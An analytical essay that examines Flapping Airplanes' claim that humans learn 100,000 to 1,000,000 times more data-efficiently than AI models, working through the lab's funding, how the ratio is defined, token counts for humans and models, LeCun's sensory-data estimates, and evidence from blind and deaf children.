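# Flapping Airplanes' claim that humans learn 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficiently than AI models

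## What Flapping Airplanes claims

Flapping Airplanes is an artificial intelligence (AI) research laboratory in San Francisco. When it launched in January 2026, it claimed that people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data to learn than existing AI models do. Its founders conclude that something basic is missing from the way AI systems learn, and that much better methods must exist, since every human brain already uses one. They have raised more than a billion dollars to look for such a method.

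Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Many researchers, including those at Flapping Airplanes, call this "sample efficiency". Compute efficiency is how little calculation a learner needs to reach that level, regardless of the amount of data. A learner can have one without the other. For example, a student who rereads one textbook twenty times uses little data but a lot of effort.

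### How a language model learns

The lab mainly compares humans with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. People often compare parameters to synapses, the connections between brain cells. The model reads text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

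Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss function then compares this prediction with the actual next token and produces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

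Post-training then teaches the pretrained model particular skills and behavior, such as answering questions politely or writing code that runs. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward successful attempts. The lab's headline figure is mostly about pretraining, because that is when a model learns from what the founders call "half the internet".

### The lab and its money

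Two of the three founders, Ben and Asher Spector, are brothers. Ben was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford and co-founded Prod, a student-run incubator that helped companies including Cursor, which makes coding software, in their early days. Asher has a doctorate in statistics from Stanford and is a former debate champion. The third founder, Aidan Smith, worked for three years at Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, while he was in college. The brothers were 25 and 26 at the launch, according to *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, which invested in the company. Cahn describes the company as a "young person's AGI lab". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

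When the lab launched on January 28, 2026, it was two months old and had 11 people. It had raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, with money from Google Ventures (GV), Sequoia Capital, Index Ventures and Menlo Ventures, according to *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), a notice from Harvard Statistics, Spector's former department. The founders chose to put off customers and revenue. Smith said customers would pull energy away from basic research, according to TBPN Digest's summary of a launch-day interview, *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026).

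Nine months later, on October 21, 2026, the company announced a further $1 billion in funding, led by Index Ventures and Lux Capital. The $6 billion valuation usually cited with this figure comes from Bloomberg's reporting, not the company's announcement (EconoTimes, *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation*, 2026). The lab still had no product on sale (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). The fourfold rise in its valuation therefore reflects what investors expect, which is very weak evidence about how people learn.

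It may be a bet on a different idea. In January Cahn wrote that data, "not compute", was the bottleneck for AI. In October Asher Spector told Bloomberg that the "basic thesis" was that demand for AI would outpace the supply of both chips and data, and Smith said the company had been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is also an investor. Getting more work out of a chip improves compute efficiency, which would be worth money even if the founders were wrong about human learning. So the lab could succeed as a business without providing evidence for or against its original claim.

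The name fits that original claim better. Cahn takes it as a reference to a more biological idea of machine intelligence. *Taking Flight*, the launch-day statement from investor Index Ventures, connects the name with the founders' wish to build a different kind of airplane.

### The claim in the lab's own words

IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes* quotes the central sentence from the lab's website, that humans are "100,000x-1,000,000x more sample efficient than existing models." startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, a startup directory entry, gives the supporting argument that current systems train on essentially all of accessible history, while people see "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood" yet "exceed AI capabilities". The lab therefore imagines models that can "think at the level of humans without ingesting half the internet".

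The passage gives a checkable upper limit for the human side of the comparison, "at most a few billion", but only a figure of speech, "half the internet", for the model side. Calculating the ratio therefore requires an assumption about how many tokens a model reads. The claimed ratio is also a range, and its upper end is ten times its lower end.

The founders present the range as an estimate and seem to expect disagreement. On their website, they offer to discuss the figure with people who dispute it and give an email address for this, disagree@flappingairplanes.com. Startups rarely invite challenges to the central number in their pitch, and it speaks well of the founders that they do.

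The same text includes an argument that matters more than the number: "The proof that this is possible is all around us". Mathematicians would call this an existence proof. One working example shows that a thing can be done, even if nobody can explain how the example works. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight, but they did not show how to build an airplane or how long it would take, and the airplanes that eventually flew did not flap their wings.

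### Several numbers, several meanings

The founders also use figures other than the range on their website. In the launch-day interview, Smith said models are thousands of times less efficient than people at learning new tasks, and also discussed what would follow from a million-fold improvement. In a February 2026 interview with TechCrunch, the founders described their goal as "1000x wins". These figures are not competing estimates of the same quantity.

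| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | The gap between the data that goes into a model and the data that a person takes in while growing up | The lab's website, as quoted by IQ.wiki |
| Thousands of times | The gap in learning a new task, between a model and a person who both know a lot already | Launch-day interview, in TBPN Digest |
| A million-fold | A hypothetical improvement in models | The same interview |
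| "1000x wins" | The improvement the lab is looking for | TechCrunch interview, February 2026 |

The website's range covers everything a person learns from nothing to adult ability, while Smith's "thousands" covers only learning after that point. Suppose a company wants its expense claims checked against its own rules. A new employee might manage after reading the manual and making a few mistakes, while a pretrained model might need thousands of corrected examples. Both bring a great deal of earlier learning to the job, which Smith's figure doesn't count. A model could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might need an enormous amount of text for its initial training and then learn new tasks quickly, or it might need only as much text as a child encounters and still learn new tasks slowly.

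Flapping Airplanes' target of a thousand-fold gain in data efficiency would be very large by the standards of the field. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Core Automation, a startup founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims for models that need 100 times less data. But by Flapping Airplanes' own estimate, people would still learn 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficiently than models after a thousand-fold gain.

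According to TBPN Digest's summary, Smith reasoned that a million-fold improvement in data efficiency would make it a million times easier to adapt AI to a particular industry. This takes a figure about learning everything from scratch and applies it to learning new tasks. If models are only thousands of times worse than people at new tasks, a million-fold gain on that measure would put them hundreds of times ahead of people. That may be possible, but the human brain is no proof of it. Smith was speaking in a live interview and someone else condensed the remark, so it would be unfair to read too much into it. Still, the difference matters commercially, because the evidence on the website is about learning from scratch, and the customers the founders have in mind would mostly be paying for new tasks.

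Index Ventures made a weaker claim, writing only that models could be "orders of magnitude more data-efficient". This weaker claim is arguably all the lab needs. If the true gap were 1,000, the lab's figure would be badly wrong, but the search for a better method would still be well worth funding. Showing that the ratio is smaller would therefore weaken the case for the research program much less than showing that the ratio has nothing to do with how brains learn.

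### The argument in steps

The founders' reasoning, spelled out, has five premises:

1. Humans reach a level of ability at least comparable to that of AI models.
2. They do so on far less data.
3. The difference comes from the way they learn. It does not come from data that the count leaves out, from what they inherit, or from the size of their brains.
4. A machine can use a learning method that is as good, or nearly.
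5. Building such a machine would be valuable.

If all five hold, it makes sense to spend a lot of money looking for the method. They are not equally secure.

**Comparable ability.** The website's claim that humans "exceed AI capabilities" is stronger than the argument requires, and it is not true in general in late 2026, when the best models outdo most people at many kinds of mental work. "Comparable" is easier to defend, but human and model abilities are hard to compare. A single model can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and medieval poetry in dozens of languages. No person can do that, and presumably some of the trillions of training tokens go toward this breadth. A ratio of data only means something at a stated level of performance, and it is hard to name a level at which a person and a model match. GV's *Better Wings*, another investor's statement, offers a different defense, which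 is that models lack the "fluidity, efficiency, and robustness of true human intelligence". Fluidity and robustness are fair points, but the comparison is supposed to establish efficiency, so efficiency can't also count as one of the abilities being compared.

**Far less data.** For text and speech, this is the safest of the five claims. The Dwarkesh Podcast, a technology interview series that also publishes essays, estimated in June 2026 that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour would take in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. The lab's ceiling for humans is higher, at a few billion, which makes its comparison conservative. People dispute whether words are the right thing to count, since a child also learns by seeing, touching and moving about, which a token count leaves out.

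**The learning method.** Most of the disagreement is about this premise, which rules out three rival explanations. The first is that the senses supply so much extra data that the human total is not small. The second is that evolution did much of the learning in advance, so a baby starts out with a great deal built in. The third is that the brain is a far larger network than any current model, and larger networks learn more from each piece of data. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong forum post, one participant concedes that the third explanation is coherent: brains may be something like language models with 100 trillion parameters, and their size may be why they are, "in certain senses", more efficient with data.

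Smith seems to have some sympathy for this. When the launch-day interviewers asked whether data-efficient models would be cheaper to run, he said they might turn out larger than today's, because the brain uses more computation per token than current models do. This is consistent with the lab's thesis, since a better method might need a bigger network. But it also means that size, rather than the method, could explain part of the gap.

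**A machine could do it.** Few people in this debate think brains learn in a way that machines never could, so the dispute is mostly about how hard the method will be to find. Cahn, one of the lab's backers, describes this kind of research as many bets, each with "a low absolute probability of working", on projects that may take five to ten years. The founders have not committed to one technique, and the options they mention include new loss functions and a replacement for gradient descent. The human example shows that at least one good method exists, but not whether a team with a billion dollars will find it this decade or whether it will run well on current chips.

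Cahn argues that data efficiency is valuable because there is only one internet, "and we've run out of it". If no more data is available, further progress depends on getting more out of the data that exists. Asher Spector says that many companies have little data of their own, that AI vendors ask them for more, and that their staff are disappointed with what the models can do without it. He also sees demand from people who work on robotics, scientific discovery and trading, where good data is scarce. Most people would agree that solving this problem is worth something, but they disagree about how much. A model that learned from very little data but cost far more to run would greatly help a robotics team with a few hundred hours of recordings. It would interest a company much less if that company already had all the data it needed and wanted lower running costs. Smith has said that he does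 not know whether running costs will rise or fall.

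## What data efficiency means and how the ratio is calculated

The lab's range of 100,000 to 1,000,000 is one amount of data divided by another. Take some level of performance, p. Let D_model(p) be the amount of data a model needs to reach that level, and D_human(p) the amount a person needs. The ratio R is then:

R(p) = D_model(p) / D_human(p)

If a person can reliably recognize a death cap mushroom after seeing 10 photographs, and a model needs 10,000, then R is 1,000. An R of 1 means the two need the same amount of data, and an R below 1 means the model is more data-efficient.

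Calculating R requires choosing a level of performance, a unit of data, a point at which to start counting, and whether to count repeated or self-generated experience. Some of these choices can change R by a factor of hundreds or thousands, so people who agree on all the facts about children and chatbots can still disagree about the lab's figure.

### Four choices behind the ratio

A model needs more data to reach higher performance, and the last few points take the most data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and web research, gives test scores for 54 copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. The model made 92% of its total improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in the first 2.5 trillion tokens. The final 1.7 trillion tokens added only 2.58 percentage points, so accepting a slightly lower score would have reduced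 the data needed by 40%.

R depends more on the kind of performance being compared than on a few points on an exam. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, quotes Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, who says that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would be "a nonsense generator" after 30 million. R is therefore well above 1 for speaking in sentences. But Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that models can learn robust linguistic patterns from 100 million words or less, so R may be close to 1 for some parts of grammar.

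The unit of data is easy to choose within one activity: words for language, hours for driving, and games for chess. But the amount of information that comes with each word varies. A toddler who hears "cup" can often see a cup, reach for it and get a response, while a model has only the surrounding text. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, lists both the sensory setting and the social exchange as possible reasons why children need so few words. If sights and sounds count as data, the human total becomes far larger.

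R can depend heavily on when the count of human data starts. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By then the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, which is about 93,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. Counting from birth instead of from the first driving lesson makes D_human more than 4,000 times larger, and R smaller by the same factor. Patel thinks self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager, even counting from birth.

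The last choice is whether to count experience that a learner repeats or generates itself. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human play and then from about 13,300 years of play against itself, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. A person can become competitive in well under a year. R is therefore at least 18 if only the human recordings count, and more than 13,000 if practice also counts.

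Researchers who run experiments on data efficiency have to decide how to count data. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on no more text than a child encounters, set a limit of 100 million words, or 10 million in its hardest category. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), training on the same text again did not count toward the limit, and neither did text generated by a model trained only on the contest's text. The organizers doubted that people go through their experiences repeatedly as models do, but noted evidence that people replay some memories.

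How a rule counts repeated data can greatly change the measured gain in data efficiency. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same scientific data many times. These matched models trained on up to 56 times more unique data for molecules, and 24 times more for DNA and crystal structures. Under BabyLM's rule, this is a big improvement in data efficiency. If each pass counts as new data, much of the improvement could disappear, depending on the number of passes.

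### Two hard cases

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a leading language model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its prompt. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt without any change to its parameters. If counting starts after pretraining, the model and a person both need one example, and R is 1. If counting starts from scratch, the model needed trillions of tokens and one example, while the person needed perhaps 200 million words and one example. R is then in the tens of thousands or more.

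The post concludes that data efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors", where priors are what a learner already assumes or knows before it sees the data being counted. That conclusion is right, but the person and the model still aren't equal. A person who learns the notation may well remember it the next day, while the model can use it only as long as the example stays in the prompt, because its parameters haven't changed. If the required performance includes remembering, one example is not enough for the model unless somebody includes it in every prompt.

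R also depends on the size of the new skill. Patel observes that an educated person doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language, whereas AI companies employ at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules for already pretrained models. So even if everyone counts only the data used after pretraining, R can be about 1 for learning a notation and very large for learning an occupation.

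DeepMind's AlphaZero is a harder case. It became stronger than any human at chess by playing about 40 million games against itself. Nobody had to collect those games, so in one sense AlphaZero needed almost no data. A person can also practice without an opponent, by replaying a game mentally or imagining how a different move would have turned out.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed this case in the comments under the LessWrong post. He argues that even if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head", the full 40 million games would still be a very important part of understanding how AlphaZero works.

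Byrnes also argues that mental replay adds little to the human total. Someone replaying a chess game in their head is mostly not paying attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new experience. Even if an imagined game took one minute, a person would need 114 years of 16-hour days to play 40 million. Another participant suggested that the brain might run simulations subconsciously, orders of magnitude faster than real life. If so, people would get far more practice than the human total counts, and the true R would be much lower. Byrnes finds this implausible, but neither offers a measurement.

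Whether to count practice depends on why someone wants the ratio. A drug company with test results for 1,500 molecules wants to know how much a model can learn from them. The company benefits if the model can study the results 1,000 times or invent useful exercises from them, so only the outside data should count. Flapping Airplanes, however, infers from the size of R that brains use a better learning method. For that purpose, practice has to count for both people and machines. Otherwise a machine that practices far more than any person could would look like a better learner.

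This matters less for the pretraining figures below, since developers have usually preferred new text to repeated text, but it matters a great deal for post-training. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while in a common form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, as Patel notes. Corpus sizes don't include those attempts.

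### Compute and energy

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is an example of progress on compute efficiency. Magic, a startup that develops coding agents, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open Chinese model, with about 50 times less calculation and for roughly half a million dollars. Such a saving could come from a smaller network, less text or both, and we can't tell which from the amount of calculation alone.

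A standard approximation, which Magic also uses, shows how data and compute are related:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to make each prediction, plus about four more to calculate the correction used in gradient descent.

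Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Now suppose a better method lets the same model learn just as much from 15 billion tokens if it goes over them 1,000 times. Data efficiency has improved a thousandfold, but compute efficiency hasn't changed, because the model still processes 15 trillion tokens in total and needs the same number of operations.

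Energy efficiency also depends on the hardware. Moving a training run to a more efficient chip reduces electricity use without changing the data or the number of operations. The brain runs on only about 20 watts, which from birth to age 18 adds up to some 3 megawatt-hours, or a few months' electricity for a typical American home. That reflects the efficiency of neurons as hardware and doesn't support a claim about how much data people need. In the article by Wilkins, Frank combines energy and data when he jokes that AI companies have to "burn down a forest" and scrape the whole of human knowledge to reproduce what a toddler does in a year.

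### How many words a person takes in

BabyLM's limit of 100 million words is based on research by Gilkerson and colleagues in 2017, which suggests that children are exposed to about 2 to 7 million spoken words a year. Over 12 years this comes to 24 to 84 million, which Warstadt and colleagues round up to 100 million. The figure covers all speech near the child, including talk meant for other people. The children in the study were between 2 and 48 months old, so the 12-year total assumes that older children hear speech at a similar rate.

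At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, the total by age 18 is 2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18, or about 210 million words. That is about 280 million tokens rather than Patel's 200 million, but the difference is small compared with the others in this calculation.

Frank gives upper and lower limits for the number of words a person hears and reads by age 20. A child in a talkative environment hears about a million words a month, and one who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years might reach 400 million. A child in an environment with little speech hears about 100,000 words a month and would reach about 30 million without reading. The blog Educating Silicon estimates 150 million.

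These totals run from 30 million to 400 million words, and people's lives do differ that much. The lab's ceiling of "at most a few billion" tokens is much higher. One way to reach it is to include what people say to themselves. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a page on a personal website, adds up the words a person hears, reads, says, writes and thinks. For someone whose work is mostly language, the upper estimate is 381,000 tokens a day, or about 4 billion over 30 adult years. At the same rate, a person would reach 2.5 billion between birth and 18. But people generate their own speech and thoughts, so if these count toward the human total, the text a model writes during training should count toward the model's.

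### How much text a model reads

Many AI companies keep the size of their training data secret, so the most reliable figures come from open models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. All four are at the low end of Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions for the leading models.

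Not every recent model uses more. The developers of ZGCM-1 used 4.19 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion. Solar's total could be higher or lower depending on the rules for counting earlier training and repeated text. Its developers began by copying some of the parameters of an earlier model, Solar Open 1, and the 12 trillion excludes the text that model was trained on. The total does include one trillion tokens from a second pass over the higher-quality part of Solar Open 2's own training text.

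### The result

The table divides the size of each corpus by each of three of the human totals. It counts one word as one token, as Patel roughly does. Converting words to tokens properly would lower the ratios in the first two columns by a quarter. The last column uses 3 billion for "a few billion".

| Tokens the model reads | BabyLM: 100 million words by age 13 | Patel: 210 million words by age 18 | The lab's ceiling: 3 billion tokens by adulthood |
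|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 150,000 | 71,000 | 5,000 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen 3) | 360,000 | 170,000 | 12,000 |
| 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout) | 400,000 | 190,000 | 13,000 |
| 100 trillion (within Patel's range) | 1,000,000 | 480,000 | 33,000 |

Counts of the words that people hear and read give ratios from about 70,000 to 1,000,000, very close to the lab's claim. The lab's own ceiling of 3 billion tokens gives only about 5,000 to 33,000. With that ceiling, a model would have to read 300 trillion tokens for a ratio of 100,000, and 3 quadrillion for a ratio of 1,000,000. Educating Silicon estimates that the web has 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text, so 300 trillion is about twice the top of that range. A model could still reach 300 trillion with repeated text, lower-quality text or text from other models, and Patel's figure of "100s of trillions" is consistent with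 that, but it is far more than any of the open models used.

The lab's two published numbers don't fit together well. The most charitable explanation is that "at most a few billion" is a deliberately generous upper limit, and that the founders used a smaller number to calculate the ratio. With a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, their range corresponds to a person who has taken in 40 to 400 million words, which is almost exactly Frank's range for a 20-year-old. On this reading, 100,000 to 1,000,000 is a fair summary of the language evidence, and the upper limit doesn't belong in the same calculation.

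Academic estimates are lower. Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude in 2023, and Warstadt and colleagues put it at three or four. The difference comes from the AI models used in the comparison, not from disagreement about children. Frank used GPT-3, with 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, with a trillion, whereas the lab's range fits the larger corpora of later models. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* claims that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2 to 7 million words a year, this implies a corpus of roughly 180 to 640 billion words, about the size of GPT-3's. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives well over a million years.

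This growth exposes a weakness in the method. Measured against BabyLM's 100 million words, the ratio is 5,000 for GPT-3 and 400,000 for Llama 4 Scout, but nobody thinks AI methods became 80 times worse at learning between the two. Developers used more text because it was plentiful and improved their models, and they often gave small models extra text because those models are cheap to run. The corpus a company chose to use is larger than D_model(p), the amount of data the model needs to reach a given level, whenever that level is below the model's final one.

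The human totals have the same flaw, since people don't need every word they hear. Frank notes that a child who hears far less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, and are as intelligent as anyone else. Counting unneeded words for humans makes the calculated ratio too low, while counting unneeded text for models makes it too high, and there is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

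### Do people and models ever reach the same level?

The definition requires the same p for both learners, and this is probably the most serious problem with the lab's number.

Models spend pretraining predicting the next word, and Oh and Linzen show that they now do it much better than people. Part of the evidence comes from reading speed. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with how long people take over each word. At first, models that predicted better also matched human reading times better. In studies from about 2022 onward, the most accurate models were a worse match, because they predict words that surprise ordinary readers. With proper names, for example, a model given the start of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born will very likely predict "Tupelo", which many people never knew or have forgotten. Models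 can also recall exact words from many pages earlier, which people can't.

A human life is too short for anyone to match this by reading more. At that level of prediction, D_human(p) has no finite value, and R is effectively zero. The model sometimes needs less data even on a task that both can do. Oh and Linzen note that a language model can in some cases memorize a passage after a few exposures, while people need many more. If p is the ability to recite a text, the model may be the more data-efficient learner.

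New physical skills give the opposite result. Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Robotics companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and their models still can't do complex, open-ended jobs. D_model(p) is therefore unknown for these jobs, and R has no known upper limit.

R therefore varies by skill, from near zero to too large to measure. The headline ratio compares everything a model has read with everything a person has heard, although the two end up with very different abilities.

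Suppose that 99% of a model's training text goes toward knowledge that no individual person has. Excluding that text would reduce a ratio of 150,000 by a factor of 100, to 1,500. The 99% figure is a guess, and probably favors the model. Another approach is to compare people with an older model that they can plausibly match. Frank wrote in 2023 that human adults pass most of the tests used on language models. If GPT-3 and Chinchilla are plausible matches, their corpora of 500 billion to a trillion tokens give ratios of about 2,400 to 10,000, using BabyLM's and Patel's totals for humans. These ratios are rough too, since GPT-3 could answer more trivia questions than most people but was much worse than most people at other things.

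Both estimates are well below the lab's range, but they are still above 1,000, at least while words are the only data that count.

A better measurement would give children and models the same test. Frank suspects that part of the apparent gap arises because models are usually tested on complex reasoning problems, while children get simple tasks with a lot of help. He mentions two attempts to test both the same way. MEWL is a set of word-learning tasks, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests common-sense understanding of other people's behavior. Even these are hard to apply fairly to a model that reads only text, because experiments with children usually include something to look at.

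## Whether sights and sounds count as training data

The sights, sounds and touch that reach a child amount to far more bytes than the words people say to the child. If all of that counts as training data, people may not be especially data-efficient, and the lab's number is so high mainly because it leaves out sensory data.

The best-known advocate of this objection is Yann LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks that recognize images. Like the founders of Flapping Airplanes, he has a financial interest in his view. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI, which builds world models (learned simulators of an environment) and has raised a reported $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

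### LeCun's estimate and its correction

In 2024, LeCun argued that a four-year-old has already taken in about 50 times more data than a large language model. He gives the calculation in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which is 10 bytes for each of their two million or so fibers:

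2,000,000 fibers × 10 bytes per second × 57,600,000 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

This is a little over a petabyte. Language models at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which at two bytes each is 2 × 10^13 bytes. Reading that much text would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day, yet by LeCun's count the four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data.

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second per fiber is much too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006, *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*) recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas while showing them films of natural scenes. The cells whose fibers make up the optic nerve sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The whole retina sent about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has roughly ten times as many of these cells, so Koch and colleagues estimated that it sends about 10 million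 bits a second. They treated every cell as independent, but neighboring cells partly repeat each other's signals, so the true rate is probably lower.

A correction to LeCun's estimate that appeared online in 2026 uses this rate and extends the count to age 12. It adds only 20% for the second eye, since both eyes see much the same scene:

1,000,000 fibers × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200,000,000 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

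The correction assumes that the model is trained on 40 trillion tokens, each carrying about 4 bits of information. A token takes more space than that to store, but English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit of new information. The corpus therefore contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and the 12-year-old has taken in 15 times as much. Under LeCun's original assumptions, the ratio at that age would be about 170.

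LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, lowered his assumed rate to one byte per second for each fiber, a tenth of his earlier figure and close to what Koch and colleagues measured. Text corpora had grown in the meantime, to about 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each. The child's total and the text total now both come to about 10^14 bytes (100 terabytes). In two years, the child had gone from a 57-fold lead to roughly a tie. LeCun still concluded that training on text alone can't produce humanlike intelligence, so his view probably never depended much on the size of that lead.

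Lex Fridman, who interviewed LeCun in 2024, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may teach more than a byte of video. LeCun's answer in the 2026 talk is that redundancy is "a feature, not a bug". A network that learns by predicting one part of its data from another can only do so if the parts are related. This explains why video can teach a network something, but not how much. At the rate Koch and colleagues estimated, an hour in a familiar bedroom adds more than four gigabytes to a child's total, yet the child may learn almost nothing from it.

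### How much of the signal counts

Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is far lower. He puts everything a person senses by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, but doesn't explain how he derived this. At 4 bits per token, spread over 18 years of waking life, this is roughly 100 to several thousand bits per second, at least a thousand times less than a human retina sends.

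Estimates can differ this much because the nervous system discards information at every stage, and people measure the signal at different stages. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's internal activity, estimates that about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, 1 million leave it, 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex and 100 or fewer reach conscious awareness. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second.

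The table totals several of these rates over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day, and compares each result with the 40-trillion-token corpus, counted at 4 bits a token.

| Where the signal is measured | Bits per second | Total by age 18, in bits | Compared with the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color-sensitive cells of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 6 × 10^17 | Person gets 3,800 times more |
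| Optic nerves (LeCun in 2024) | 160 million | 6 × 10^16 | Person gets 380 times more |
| One optic nerve (Koch and colleagues) | 10 million | 4 × 10^15 | Person gets 24 times more |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 4 × 10^12 | Model gets 42 times more |
| Conscious awareness (*The restless brain*) | 100 | 4 × 10^10 | Model gets 4,200 times more |
| Behavior (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 4 × 10^9 | Model gets 42,000 times more |

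The top and bottom rows describe the same person but differ by eight orders of magnitude. The bottom row is about a billion tokens by adulthood, which is within the lab's ceiling of "at most a few billion".

Zheng and Meister base their figure on many kinds of skilled performance. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, which is 10 bits a second at five letters a word and one bit a letter. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so the champion takes in about 12 bits a second. People memorizing binary digits take in about 5 bits a second. Even someone who learned at the rate of a champion card memorizer, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

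All of these tasks are deliberate, but the brain might also absorb a great deal without the person noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself, but narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to about 40 conveys only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are just as compact, and that nobody has made a convincing case that people unconsciously absorb large amounts of information. But the kitten calculation only covers very simple regularities. Knowing how cloth folds or how a dog is about to move surely takes more than a few bits, and people pick up much of that without trying.

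The 10-bit figure also can't simply replace the human total in the ratio, because it measures what people extract from their surroundings, while the corpus size measures what developers give a model. A model doesn't retain everything it reads either, so comparing what people keep with what a model receives would overstate people's relative efficiency by an unknown amount.

Another possible approach is to count only the data a learner needs, since that is how data efficiency is defined. If a child can lose most of a sensory stream and still reach the same level, then the lost part wasn't needed, regardless of its size.

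### People who grow up without sight or hearing

Patel's main reply to the sensory objection is that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense but don't lack general intelligence, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart. He cites no studies, but much of what developmental psychologists have found supports his argument.

Neither sight nor hearing is necessary for language or abstract thought. LeCun's estimate counts only data from the optic nerve, and children who are blind from birth receive none of it. They generally start to talk at about the usual age or a little later, and they learn to use even words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. Deaf children whose parents sign to them reach the main milestones of language at about the same ages as hearing children.

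However, most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom don't know sign language when the child is born. If hearing devices don't give these children good access to speech, they can spend their first years with very little language of any kind. Many then have lasting trouble with grammar, and some are late to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Deaf children who learn sign language early mostly avoid these problems, so deafness itself doesn't cause them.

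Comparing these children with blind children gives evidence against measuring training data in bytes. A deaf child without early language gets the full visual stream, about 100 terabytes by age four on LeCun's revised figures. A blind child gets none of it but hears plenty of speech. The deaf child receives far more data by volume, yet is at greater risk of a lasting language delay. Even a small amount of language apparently gives children something they can't get from far more visual data.

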